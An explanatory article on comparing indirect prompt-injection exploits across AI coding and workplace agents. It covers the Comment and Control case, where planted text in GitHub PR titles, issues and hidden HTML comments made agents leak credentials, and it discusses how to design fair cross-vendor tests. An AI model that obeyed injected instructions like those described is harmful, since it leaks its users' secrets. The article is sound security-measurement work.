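# Re-running published agent exploits across vendors: what the comparison shows and how to do it properly

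## What a cross-vendor exploit comparison is

A cross-vendor exploit comparison is a security test in which researchers try one attack on similar AI agents from several companies and report which products it worked on. The results often appear in a table with a row for each product and a mark for success or failure. The attacks are mostly indirect prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read during a task.

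### Agents and planted instructions

An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model takes in text and produces text, and the software around it turns some of that output into actions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists tools that search files, edit them and run commands on the user's machine. Some of these tools require the user's permission. The agent picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until the task is finished.

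Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. In direct injection, the attacker types that text to the assistant. In indirect injection, the attacker plants it in a web page, file or message that someone else's agent will read. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's web page that contains a line telling any AI reader to forward the worker's recent invoices to an outside address. If the agent has access to the mailbox and follows the line, the invoices leak even though the worker did nothing careless.

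Agents can make this mistake because the vendor's rules, the user's request and the supplier's page all reach the model as text. Language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains. Vendors label outside material as untrusted and train their models to ignore instructions in it. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comment and Control* that these measures are useful but give no enforceable guarantee. They consider limits built into the surrounding software stronger, though often incomplete.

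The harm an exploit can do depends on what the agent can reach. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with none of these would be fairly safe but of little use for most purposes.

### Why one attack idea can affect many products

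Coding agents are an example of how the same weakness ends up in several companies' products. Many of them work on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and discuss software. Each project is stored in a repository. Outsiders can propose a change to the code, called a pull request, or open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature. GitHub's Actions service runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in the repository, such as the arrival of a new pull request.

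Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ship an agent for these workflows. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. The agents do much the same job, reading text from outsiders while holding the repository's credentials, which are the keys and tokens that programs use as passwords to one another. An attacker who learns that text in an issue can steer one agent has good reason to try the others.

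The overlap extends to tools that run on a developer's own machine. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists code comments and project documentation as injection routes for both Claude Code and Cline, a rival coding agent. It attributes a similar risk in the code editor Cursor to the contents of the user's workspace.

Vendors also adopt one another's design habits. The command-line agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all look in the repository for a configuration file and treat its contents as instructions from the project's owner. Isbarov and colleagues showed that an outsider could add such a file to a proposed change and thereby instruct the agent reviewing it. Sometimes the shared weakness is in ordinary program code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini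 CLI and GitHub Copilot that the firm AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. All four could fetch a plugin at a fixed, reviewed version, but none verified that the code it received matched the code reviewers had approved.

The same weakness can produce different results across vendors because each vendor's product combines a model with surrounding software, permissions and safeguards, any of which can decide the outcome. Isbarov and colleagues took two attacks on Claude Code on GitHub and re-ran them on GitLab and Hugging Face. One, an attempt to steal an access token through a pull request's description, failed in all five attempts on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent does not separate outsiders' text from its operator's instructions, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this.

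### Exploits, payloads, runs and outcomes

An exploit is a published, working demonstration of an attack on a particular product. It includes a payload, which is the exact text or file that carries the attacker's instructions. It also includes everything else the demonstration depends on: where the attacker puts the payload, what triggers the agent, and which permissions the agent has. Two exploits can use the same idea but have quite different payloads.

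A run is one complete attempt of one payload against one product, in a fresh session so that nothing carries over from earlier attempts. The product "broke" if the agent carries out the planted instruction, and "held" if the agent receives the payload but does not carry out the instruction. If the payload never reaches the agent, the run counts as "not reached".

That last outcome is easy to overlook. Isbarov and colleagues describe an attack in which the workflow never starts if the pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the repository, because GitHub leaves out information the workflow needs. A tester who recorded that run as "held" would be crediting the product with resisting an attack that never reached the agent.

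### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment and Control: Prompt Injection to Credential Theft*, which compares Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan (2026) writes that he first found the weakness in Anthropic's product, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to see whether the same class of attack worked elsewhere. The title plays on "command and control", the security term for the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In these attacks GitHub was that channel, carrying the planted text in and the stolen credentials out, so the attacker needed no server.

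Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws and posts its findings as comments. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* reports that it caught a serious vulnerability before the code was merged. Guan put his instructions in the title of a pull request, which the product copied into the model's prompt without sanitizing it. The agent ran the commands in the title and reported their output as a security finding. The output contained a GitHub access token and an Anthropic API key, which lets its holder use the company's models at the owner's expense. Both appeared in a comment on the pull request and in the workflow's log, where few people would notice them.

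With Google's product, which handles routine tasks such as sorting issues, the instructions were in an issue's title and in a series of comments beneath it. The Next Web reports that part of the planted text was disguised as trusted material, which let it override the agent's safety instructions. The agent then published its own Gemini API key in a public comment on the issue.

Copilot Agent works differently. A person assigns it an issue, and it writes code and opens its own pull request. Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which is in the page's source but does not appear on screen, so the person assigning the issue would see only a harmless request. GitHub had also built more defences than the other two vendors. Besides the safeguards in the model and its prompt, it kept secrets out of the settings visible to the agent's commands, scanned outgoing code for credentials, and restricted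 network connections with a firewall. Guan got past all of these. The firewall, for instance, had to allow traffic to GitHub because the agent's job is to send code there. Copilot exposed four credentials in a file it added to its own pull request.

The attacks also differed in what they required of the victim. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically when the outsider's text arrived, whereas Copilot started only after a person assigned it the issue. Guan notes that not every repository using these products was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds a repository's secrets from workflows started by a pull request from an outsider's copy. Some maintainers have lifted that restriction, which creates the danger, but he does not estimate how many.

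### How the vendors responded

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, all three vendors confirmed the findings and paid a bug bounty, which is a reward for outsiders who report flaws privately. The vendors disagreed about what the bounties were for.

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. It asked whether the technique could also take GitHub tokens, confirmed that it could, and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 on the industry's ten-point scale, both in the "critical" band. It paid $100 in November. Anthropic told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked one of the commands he had used, and added a warning to its documentation. The project's public description, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, now advises using the tool only on trusted pull requests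 and having a maintainer approve workflow runs for all external contributors. This suggests that Anthropic considers the flaw critical but does not support the use in which Guan found it.

Google accepted the report through its reward programme and paid $1,337. Guan's post gives no severity rating from Google. SecurityWeek later reported, citing Guan, that Google responded by adding more protective wording to the agent's standing instructions but did not change the agent's tools.

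GitHub first closed the report as informative, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that its designers had meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, classifying the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

The payments are a poor guide to severity, since the flaw rated critical earned the least. The fixes are also hard to assess. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's product still works in principle and would only need an updated payload, but he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

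None of the vendors published an advisory (a public notice telling users of a flaw) or assigned a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities). The Next Web notes that, as a result, automated scanners had nothing to flag, and people whose workflows were set to use an older version might never learn that they were exposed. Other flaws in coding agents did receive CVEs later in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes one in Gemini CLI, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports one in Claude Code.

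### One pattern, three attacks

Guan presents the work as the first public demonstration of a single prompt injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. The claim to be first needs a narrow reading. Isbarov and colleagues cite PromptPwnd, a December 2025 report by R. Daelman of Aikido Security, which had already shown that text in pull requests and issues could hijack AI-driven GitHub workflows.

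The exploits do share a single pattern. In each case an outsider wrote something on GitHub, an agent read it as part of its task and ran commands that the text called for, and credentials leaked out through GitHub. Guan argues that the cause is architectural, because the agents have to read strangers' text to do their work, and they process it in the same place where they hold secrets and powerful tools. He compares the attack to phishing, which succeeds because employees also have to open messages from outside the company.

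Guan and his colleagues built three exploits on the same pattern, fitting each to its target. The exploits differed in the payload, its hiding place, the event that triggered the agent, the defences in the way and the form in which the credentials came out. Their post does not include a count of failed attempts.

The Comment and Control flaw is real. The agents disclosed working credentials, and the vendors confirmed the reports and paid for them, including one that had initially dismissed the report it received.

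Three demonstrations are too few to show whether the flaw is widespread. Fendley and colleagues, a group that includes Guan, Liu and Zhong, later built a program that searches for such weaknesses and writes a payload to suit each workflow. Among 112,568 workflows from active GitHub repositories, it found 4,174 that an attacker could hijack, spread over 15 widely used GitHub Actions. That is a little under 4 per cent, but the repositories were not selected for using agents, so the share among workflows with agents is presumably higher. Isbarov and colleagues got more mixed results with their own attacks. Every provider they tested was open to at least one serious attack, but instructions placed in the text of pull requests and issues, the route closest to Guan's, failed every time on six of the nine models. How common the weakness appears to be depends a good deal on how much effort the attacker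 puts into each target.

Guan's demonstrations don't show which product is safer, though a buyer is likely to care about that most. Copilot had the most layers of defence and needed a person to start it, yet it leaked the most credentials. Anthropic's agent was exploited through a pull request title, but Anthropic now tells customers not to expose it to strangers' pull requests. One successful exploit is enough to show that a flaw exists, but weighing these facts to rank the products takes a test designed for that purpose.

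## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

A table of products that held and products that broke can serve as evidence for three claims of rising strength:

1. This product can be broken.
2. Product A breaks more often than product B under this attack.
3. Product A is safer than product B.

A tester may have evidence only for the first, while a reader choosing a product takes away the third. Testers can avoid this by settling on the claim before running anything. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote it for automated tests of what models can do. They left red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) out of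 scope, but the advice applies there just as well.

### The evidence each claim needs

A single successful attack proves that a product can be broken. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, writes that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Guan stole working credentials from each of three agents, which was enough to show that all three could be broken. The tester has to confirm that the attack worked and record the product's version and settings, since the proof covers only those.

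How often the attack works is a separate question, though vendors may care about it. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents in its safety bug bounty only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five would not qualify, but it could still be useful to an attacker who can plant the same text in many places.

To show that A breaks more often than B, a tester needs repeated runs on both products, with the same definition of a break and the same number of attempts for each. This can take thousands of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a system that does harm in 1 per cent of independent trials. With 299 trials, the chance of seeing no harm falls below 5 per cent. But a tester who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a second system's rate is half as high needs about 3,679 trials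 on each system. The tester needs fewer trials if the products break more often.

The phrase "under this attack" also needs defining, because it could mean one exact payload or a whole family of reworded versions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, similarly separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Running one payload a thousand times gives a precise answer about that payload, but a tester who wants to know about the method behind it needs many variants.

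The claim that product A is safer than product B covers attacks that the tester never ran. Suppose A breaks in 10 per cent of runs under one exploit and 60 per cent under another, while B breaks in 30 per cent and 5 per cent. A tester who has only the first exploit will conclude that A is safer, and more runs will only make the estimates for that exploit more precise. If attackers use the two exploits equally often, A breaks twice as often as B. Kaur formally states the general point that a clean result on the attacks in a test puts no upper limit on harm in actual use without some assumption about how the test relates to actual use.

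Gaps of this size do occur. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested two kinds of attack on agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in simulated tasks such as email and banking. When the agents had no defence beyond the model's own training, planted instructions succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and attacks that made an outsider's text pass for trusted data succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. Someone who had tried only planted instructions would have thought the agents nearly immune. The experiment shows that one attack's success rate can be a poor guide to another's, but it used only one model, so it doesn't show that the ranking of vendors changes with the attack.

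### Rates as estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which attack success rates, loosely the share of attempts that succeed, support a comparison. The six researchers, all at Microsoft, work mainly with jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but they expect the same reasoning to apply to other red teaming that produces rates.

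They start from an imaginary clinical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent on the standard treatment. The difference is a fact about the patients in the trial. Saying that the new treatment would help other patients is an inference, which depends on how well the trial's patients represent them. Calling the treatment superior is a further judgement, because side effects, cost and access matter as well as survival.

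The measured survival rate is an estimate. The estimand is the quantity the researchers want to know, here the survival rate among all patients who might receive the treatment. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and its estimand might be the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds against a product as customers use it. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare two rates are really comparing their estimands, often without saying what those are.

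They define the estimand through a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- **Success criteria** specify exactly which behaviour counts as a successful attack.
- **A distribution of goals** describes what attackers are trying to achieve and how often they pursue each aim.
- **Conditions** cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, including whether the attacker developed the attack on the target itself or on some other system.

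For attacks like Guan's, the success criterion might be that a working credential appears where the attacker can read it. The goals might include stealing access tokens and altering code, in the proportions that real attackers attempt them. The conditions might allow the attacker to open issues but not to edit the repository, and would state what the agent is allowed to do. A published exploit comes with only one goal and one set of conditions, so the distribution of goals that a general safety claim depends on has to come from another source.

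On this account, a comparison of rates is sound if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, means that the quantities being estimated (the estimands) are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement. The second, measurement validity, means that the measured rates accurately reflect the estimands. Larger samples reduce random error but don't fix a failure of either requirement.

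### 392 attempts against one

The paper's main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak named Generation Exploitation. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model, against 0.31 for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that their method was more effective.

Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and collected eight responses at each, for a total of 392 per harmful request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if a judge, also a trained model, classed that response as harmful. Greedy Coordinate Gradient refines a string of text that the attacker adds to the request. Huang and colleagues refined each string for 500 rounds but then took only one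 response.

The 0.89 is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 is the chance that a single response is. These can differ greatly. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these figures. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting Greedy Coordinate Gradient as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 rounds works.

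They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 requests from a large study of jailbreaks, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses highly varied. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success attributed to clever attacks.

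Researchers can easily make the same mistake with agents. A researcher might spend a week adjusting an exploit until it works on one vendor's product, then try it once, unchanged, on a rival's. If it fails there, the apparent difference between vendors may only reflect how much more effort the researcher put into attacking the first product.

### Coherent comparisons with bad measurements

Even when the estimands match, the test material may not fit them. Among the 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Answering such requests doesn't make a model unsafe. Agent tests can have the same fault if the planted instruction is harmless,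 such as adding a stray phrase to a summary, because an agent that follows it might still refuse to send out a password. A judge that misreads one product's output more often than another's can also create an apparent difference where none exists.

Running the same test on every product does not guarantee a valid comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose questions a developer has since used in training. The questions are unchanged, but scores from before and after that training don't mean the same thing. A vendor's response to a published exploit can have a similar effect. Anthropic blocked one of the commands Guan had used, so his original payload might now fail on its product even if a slightly altered one would succeed.

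### Choices to write down first

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the tester samples. For agents, testers need to write down at least five choices before the first run.

**A comparison can test the model or the whole product.** *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 120 simulated workplace cases. Each attack planted text in an email, a web page or a skill file, which contains working instructions for the agent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0 per cent of cases when it ran in the agent framework OpenClaw and 48.6 per cent when it ran in another framework, Nanobot. The most dangerous route was skill files on OpenClaw and email on Nanobot.

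The exact size of the gap is doubtful. With 40 cases for each route and one outcome per case, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5 per cent, as all the OpenClaw figures are. Nanobot's rate for web pages is 33.3 per cent, which is not a multiple of 2.5, so Wei and colleagues may have used fewer cases there or counted them differently.

The framework also matters more for some models than for others. In simulated travel tasks, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) finds that a framework's guardrails can cut vulnerability substantially, but only where the model lacks strong protection. Comparing models is still legitimate, as NIST did when it found DeepSeek's more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading US models, but a buyer cannot assume that products built on those models will rank the same way.

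**Default or hardened settings.** OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, which the company extended to personal accounts in June. The setting makes it harder for a hijacked session to send data out. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, it disables agent mode and restricts browsing to stored copies of pages. The setting does not change network access in Codex, and a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

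A tester who compared ChatGPT in this mode with a rival's default settings would be giving OpenAI credit for having switched features off. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, so comparing default settings better reflects what most customers face. A company that handles sensitive data may care more about how the hardened versions compare.

Smaller changes can matter too. In *Skill-Inject* (2026), a security warning in the agent's instructions made attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 less successful but made little difference to GPT-5.1-Max. Adding the same warning to every product could therefore widen, close or reverse a gap between them. Because a defence can also block legitimate work, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the agent's performance on ordinary tasks alongside the attack results. It also says to report the versions, permissions,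 computing budget and exact boundary between trusted and untrusted material.

What the comparison shows depends partly on whether a user is supervising the agent. Some agents ask before they act. If the tester approves every request, the result reflects a careless user as much as a weak product. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. Supervision also affects what should count as a successful attack. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), one judge checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and another examined its visible reply, including whether it concealed the attack. An attack had to satisfy every judge that applied to it. That rule is sensible for a supervised agent, but for an unattended one it would miss attacks that caused harm without concealing it, even though nobody was there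 to see the reply.

The competition's organisers divided the number of successful attacks on each model by the number of chats with it, which gave 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can start hundreds of chats has a higher chance of succeeding at least once than these per-chat rates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's findings can also depend significantly on its make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A tester should therefore fix the number of attempts and state whether the attacker may learn from failures.

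**The choice of harm** can completely change the result of a comparison. If two products have different weak points, it can decide which one does better. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, but it leaked other data in 65 per cent of the cases designed to make it do so. GPT-5.1 leaked other data in 93 per cent and did the other two things in 60 to 63 per cent. Sonnet did better on all three, but a report limited to credentials would have made it look almost invulnerable.

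### What simple comparisons are good for

The workshop paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Chouldechova's 2025 paper is less pessimistic and gives conditions under which they can be. Kaur accepts the criticisms of current practice but rejects the conclusion some have drawn that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. On this view, a test supports some definite claims, and the tester has to work out which.

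Much red teaming makes no claim about rates. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt existence proofs, which produce examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is. Comment and Control is mostly work of this kind. Guan did not need equal effort on each product or a count of failed attempts to show that all three could leak credentials, and the vendors did not need them to start on fixes.

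Several existence proofs together can also reveal a shared design flaw. If the same attack idea works on products from companies that each train their own models and build their own safeguards, the cause is probably something the products have in common rather than one company's mistake. Guan pointed to the mixing of strangers' text with secrets and powerful tools. This kind of finding can be more useful than a ranking because it gives every vendor with the same design a reason to change it, including vendors that nobody tested.

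However, an exploit that reliably exposes a shared flaw tends to be poor at ranking the products that share it. Kaur shows why by asking what an evaluator learns when an attack fails. Suppose an attack procedure succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failure then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the procedure instead succeeds against 85 per cent of safe systems, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a test of coding agents that act on the physical world, reports a similar problem. Indirect injection succeeded between 82 and 91 per cent of the time across five model configurations, so it barely distinguished them. Rates varied more in tests of robustness and deliberate misuse, from 50 to 100 per cent.

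A narrow comparison of rates can be useful on its own. When attackers are already using a payload, someone who must choose an agent this week has good reason to ask which products that exact payload breaks, and how often. The payload is then the whole population of interest, at least until the attackers change it.

Some evidence also suggests that rankings carry over between types of attack. Wei and colleagues tested five models on OpenClaw and found the same order whether the planted text came in a skill file, an email or a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant each time and GPT-5.1 the least. A tester who had used only the emails would have predicted the other two rankings correctly. But that prediction would have rested on 40 different email cases, and one team wrote the attacks for all three routes. A single published payload would be much weaker evidence for such a prediction.

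## Choosing which published exploit to re-run

Researchers publish exploits that worked, so a published exploit has already broken at least one product, usually the one its author was studying. That product enters the comparison with a known failure, unlike the others. This source bias can make the original target rank last even when every product is equally weak.

Suppose each of five products breaks under one in ten of the attacks researchers try, independently of the others. A researcher tries attacks on product A until one works, then runs that one on the other four. The chance that all four withstand it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so A would be the only product to break in roughly two out of three comparisons, even though it is no worse than the rest. Running the tests more carefully would not help, because the bias comes from using A's result to choose the exploit.

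If Guan had sent his payload for Anthropic's product unchanged to Google's and GitHub's agents and both had resisted it, that would have been weak evidence that they were safer.

How hard the original target was to break also matters. Exploits that beat a well-defended model tend to work on others, while those that beat a weak one often fail on stronger models. The best evidence for this comes from a large public competition.

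### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and protection for AI systems, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with help from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

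The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside content and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as adding a backdoor to a program it was supposed to repair. In most scenarios the attacker also had to make the agent hide this from the user.

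Participants did not know which model they were attacking. The platform gave each model a different invented name for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by those names. It preselected the first model on the list, so the default was effectively random. This made it hard for participants to single out a vendor they disliked or a model with a reputation for being easy to attack.

Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate (0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest (8.5 per cent of about 19,600). Outside the four pilot scenarios, participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13. Gemini was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9 per cent in its tool scenarios. Without the computer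 scenarios, it would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that contributed to the analysis, thinks such results can help people choose between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses how sharply the models differed, and notes that the differences did not follow capability in any uniform way. The competition paper is more guarded. It warns against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, and gives several reasons:

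- Participants spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios.
- The attacker could read the whole conversation before writing the payload and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know this much.
- The agent had only one turn in which to respond, so nobody could build up an attack over several exchanges.
- Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them run in front of their models.

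The generous terms for attackers probably raised every model's success rate, and they don't obviously favour one model over another. Uneven effort is a bigger concern for a ranking. The researchers defend theirs by pointing out that most models drew between 130 and 160 participants and that the number of participants had no clear relation to the success rate. That helps, but about 50 people accounted for some 88 per cent of the activity, so a few skilled attackers could have changed a model's score by choosing where to spend their time. The ranking also compares models rather than products, because the filters were missing.

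### Re-running the attacks that worked

Gray Swan then re-ran successful attacks on other models, as a tester does with a published exploit, but on a large scale. It took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on all 13 models and two extra ones. Models that cannot read images were tested on 2,449 of the attacks. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed against.

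How well an attack transferred depended heavily on its source, as these results show:

| Model the attacks first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (re-run on its source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

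Attacks that broke Opus, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models about half the time or more, while attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus.

Many attacks failed even on the model they had originally broken. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. A published exploit may therefore fail on the product it was published against, which is one reason to run it more than once.

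These failures reduce source bias but do not remove it. About 67 attacks, or 2.5 per cent of the whole pool, worked on Opus. Only 44 attacks in the pool were originally found against Opus, but if half of those worked again, they made up about a third of its failures. In that case, leaving out all 44 would lower its rate to about 1.7 per cent. The researchers kept each model's own attacks in its total for consistency, so all 13 original models have somewhat inflated failure rates.

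The two models added afterwards do not. In the pool, 16 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 344 of the attacks had been chosen because they worked on the older model. This source bias cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all 344 had worked again, removing them would lower the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro only to about 37 per cent.

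Gemini 2.5 Pro's relative position also changed. It was the weakest model in the open competition by a wide margin, but in the transfer test it did better than Qwen3 VL, which failed against 53 per cent of the attacks, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, which failed against 51 per cent. The researchers don't explain the change. One possible reason is that the limit of nine attacks per scenario reduced the weight of Gemini's many failures in a few scenarios. Another is that competitors could study a model's replies and adjust, while the transfer test mostly used attacks written for other targets, and a model that is easy to break directly may be less vulnerable to those.

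Most of the ranking stayed the same, however. The Claude models were again the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, with the Nova and open-weight models generally behind. A tester with thousands of attacks from 13 sources could have recovered the broad ranking, but could not have safely relied on any single source.

### Why strong sources transfer better

The competition paper suggests that an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work on weak models but fail on more robust ones. Dziemian (2026), the paper's first-named author, goes further in a post on Gray Swan's website, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, writing that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything.

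That claim is too strong for the evidence. A typical attack that broke Opus still failed on many other models, and the figures come from only 44 attacks. All of them came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone broke Opus. If those scenarios were easier to attack in general, attacks from them would do well on every model, whatever their quality. A fairer test would compare attacks that broke strong models with attacks that broke weak ones within the same scenario.

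Participants' habits may also have contributed. They could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which the paper acknowledges may have inflated transfer. Someone who moved from weak models to Opus this way would end up with an attack that had already worked on several models.

None of this changes the practical problem for a tester, because the pattern affects a comparison whatever causes it.

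### The same five products with two exploits

Imagine five products, with A the hardest to break and E the easiest. One tester re-runs an exploit first found on E, and another re-runs an exploit first found on A. These results are invented but fit the pattern in the Arena:

| Product | Exploit first found on E | Exploit first found on A |
|---|---|---|
| A (strongest) | Held | Broke |
| B | Held | Broke |
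| C | Held | Held |
| D | Broke | Broke |
| E (weakest) | Broke | Broke |

Both testers ran their tests correctly on the same products. The first reports that A, B and C are safe and can't tell them apart, while the second reports that C is the safest and that A is no better than E.

C did well in the second test by luck. Suppose the exploit from A has a 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent chance of breaking B, C, D and E respectively, and that the results are independent. All four would break only about 17 per cent of the time. Usually at least one product would resist the exploit and look like the winner, though it might not be particularly strong.

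Which exploit is more useful depends on the decision. The exploit developed on E is a reasonable minimum standard, because a product that fails it has a weakness most competitors have fixed. It doesn't help a buyer choosing between A and B. The exploit developed on A would be hard enough to distinguish between them, but it is biased against A. That buyer needs an exploit developed on a third product that is roughly as hard to break as A and B.

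### Old and public attacks

Publicly available exploits are often relatively weak. Gray Swan released 95 of the competition's attacks, choosing ones that had worked on Qwen3 VL but had not transferred to any closed model. This was a responsible choice, since it avoided giving people working attacks on commercial products. But because of this selection, a tester who ran all 95 on the same commercial models would find that the attacks almost always fail. Testers who want the full set can ask Gray Swan to run it for them.

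An exploit's age has a similar effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, tested 11 models with one fixed attack from AgentDojo, an academic benchmark from 2024. The attack, which poses as a message from the user, succeeded in 43.4 per cent of 949 attempts on Inkling 1T and 32.5 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B, but in 0.1 per cent or less on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The test clearly identifies the weak models but can't rank the top three.

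These attempts succeeded against Reflection's own model, Beam, 3.1 per cent of the time. When Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that gets up to 200 attempts at each scenario, individual prompt injection attempts also rarely succeeded. But by continuing to search, Shade could still find a successful attack for most scenarios in prompt injection and several other areas. A low score on an old attack therefore doesn't show how a product would do against someone who keeps trying.

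### Choosing a fairer set

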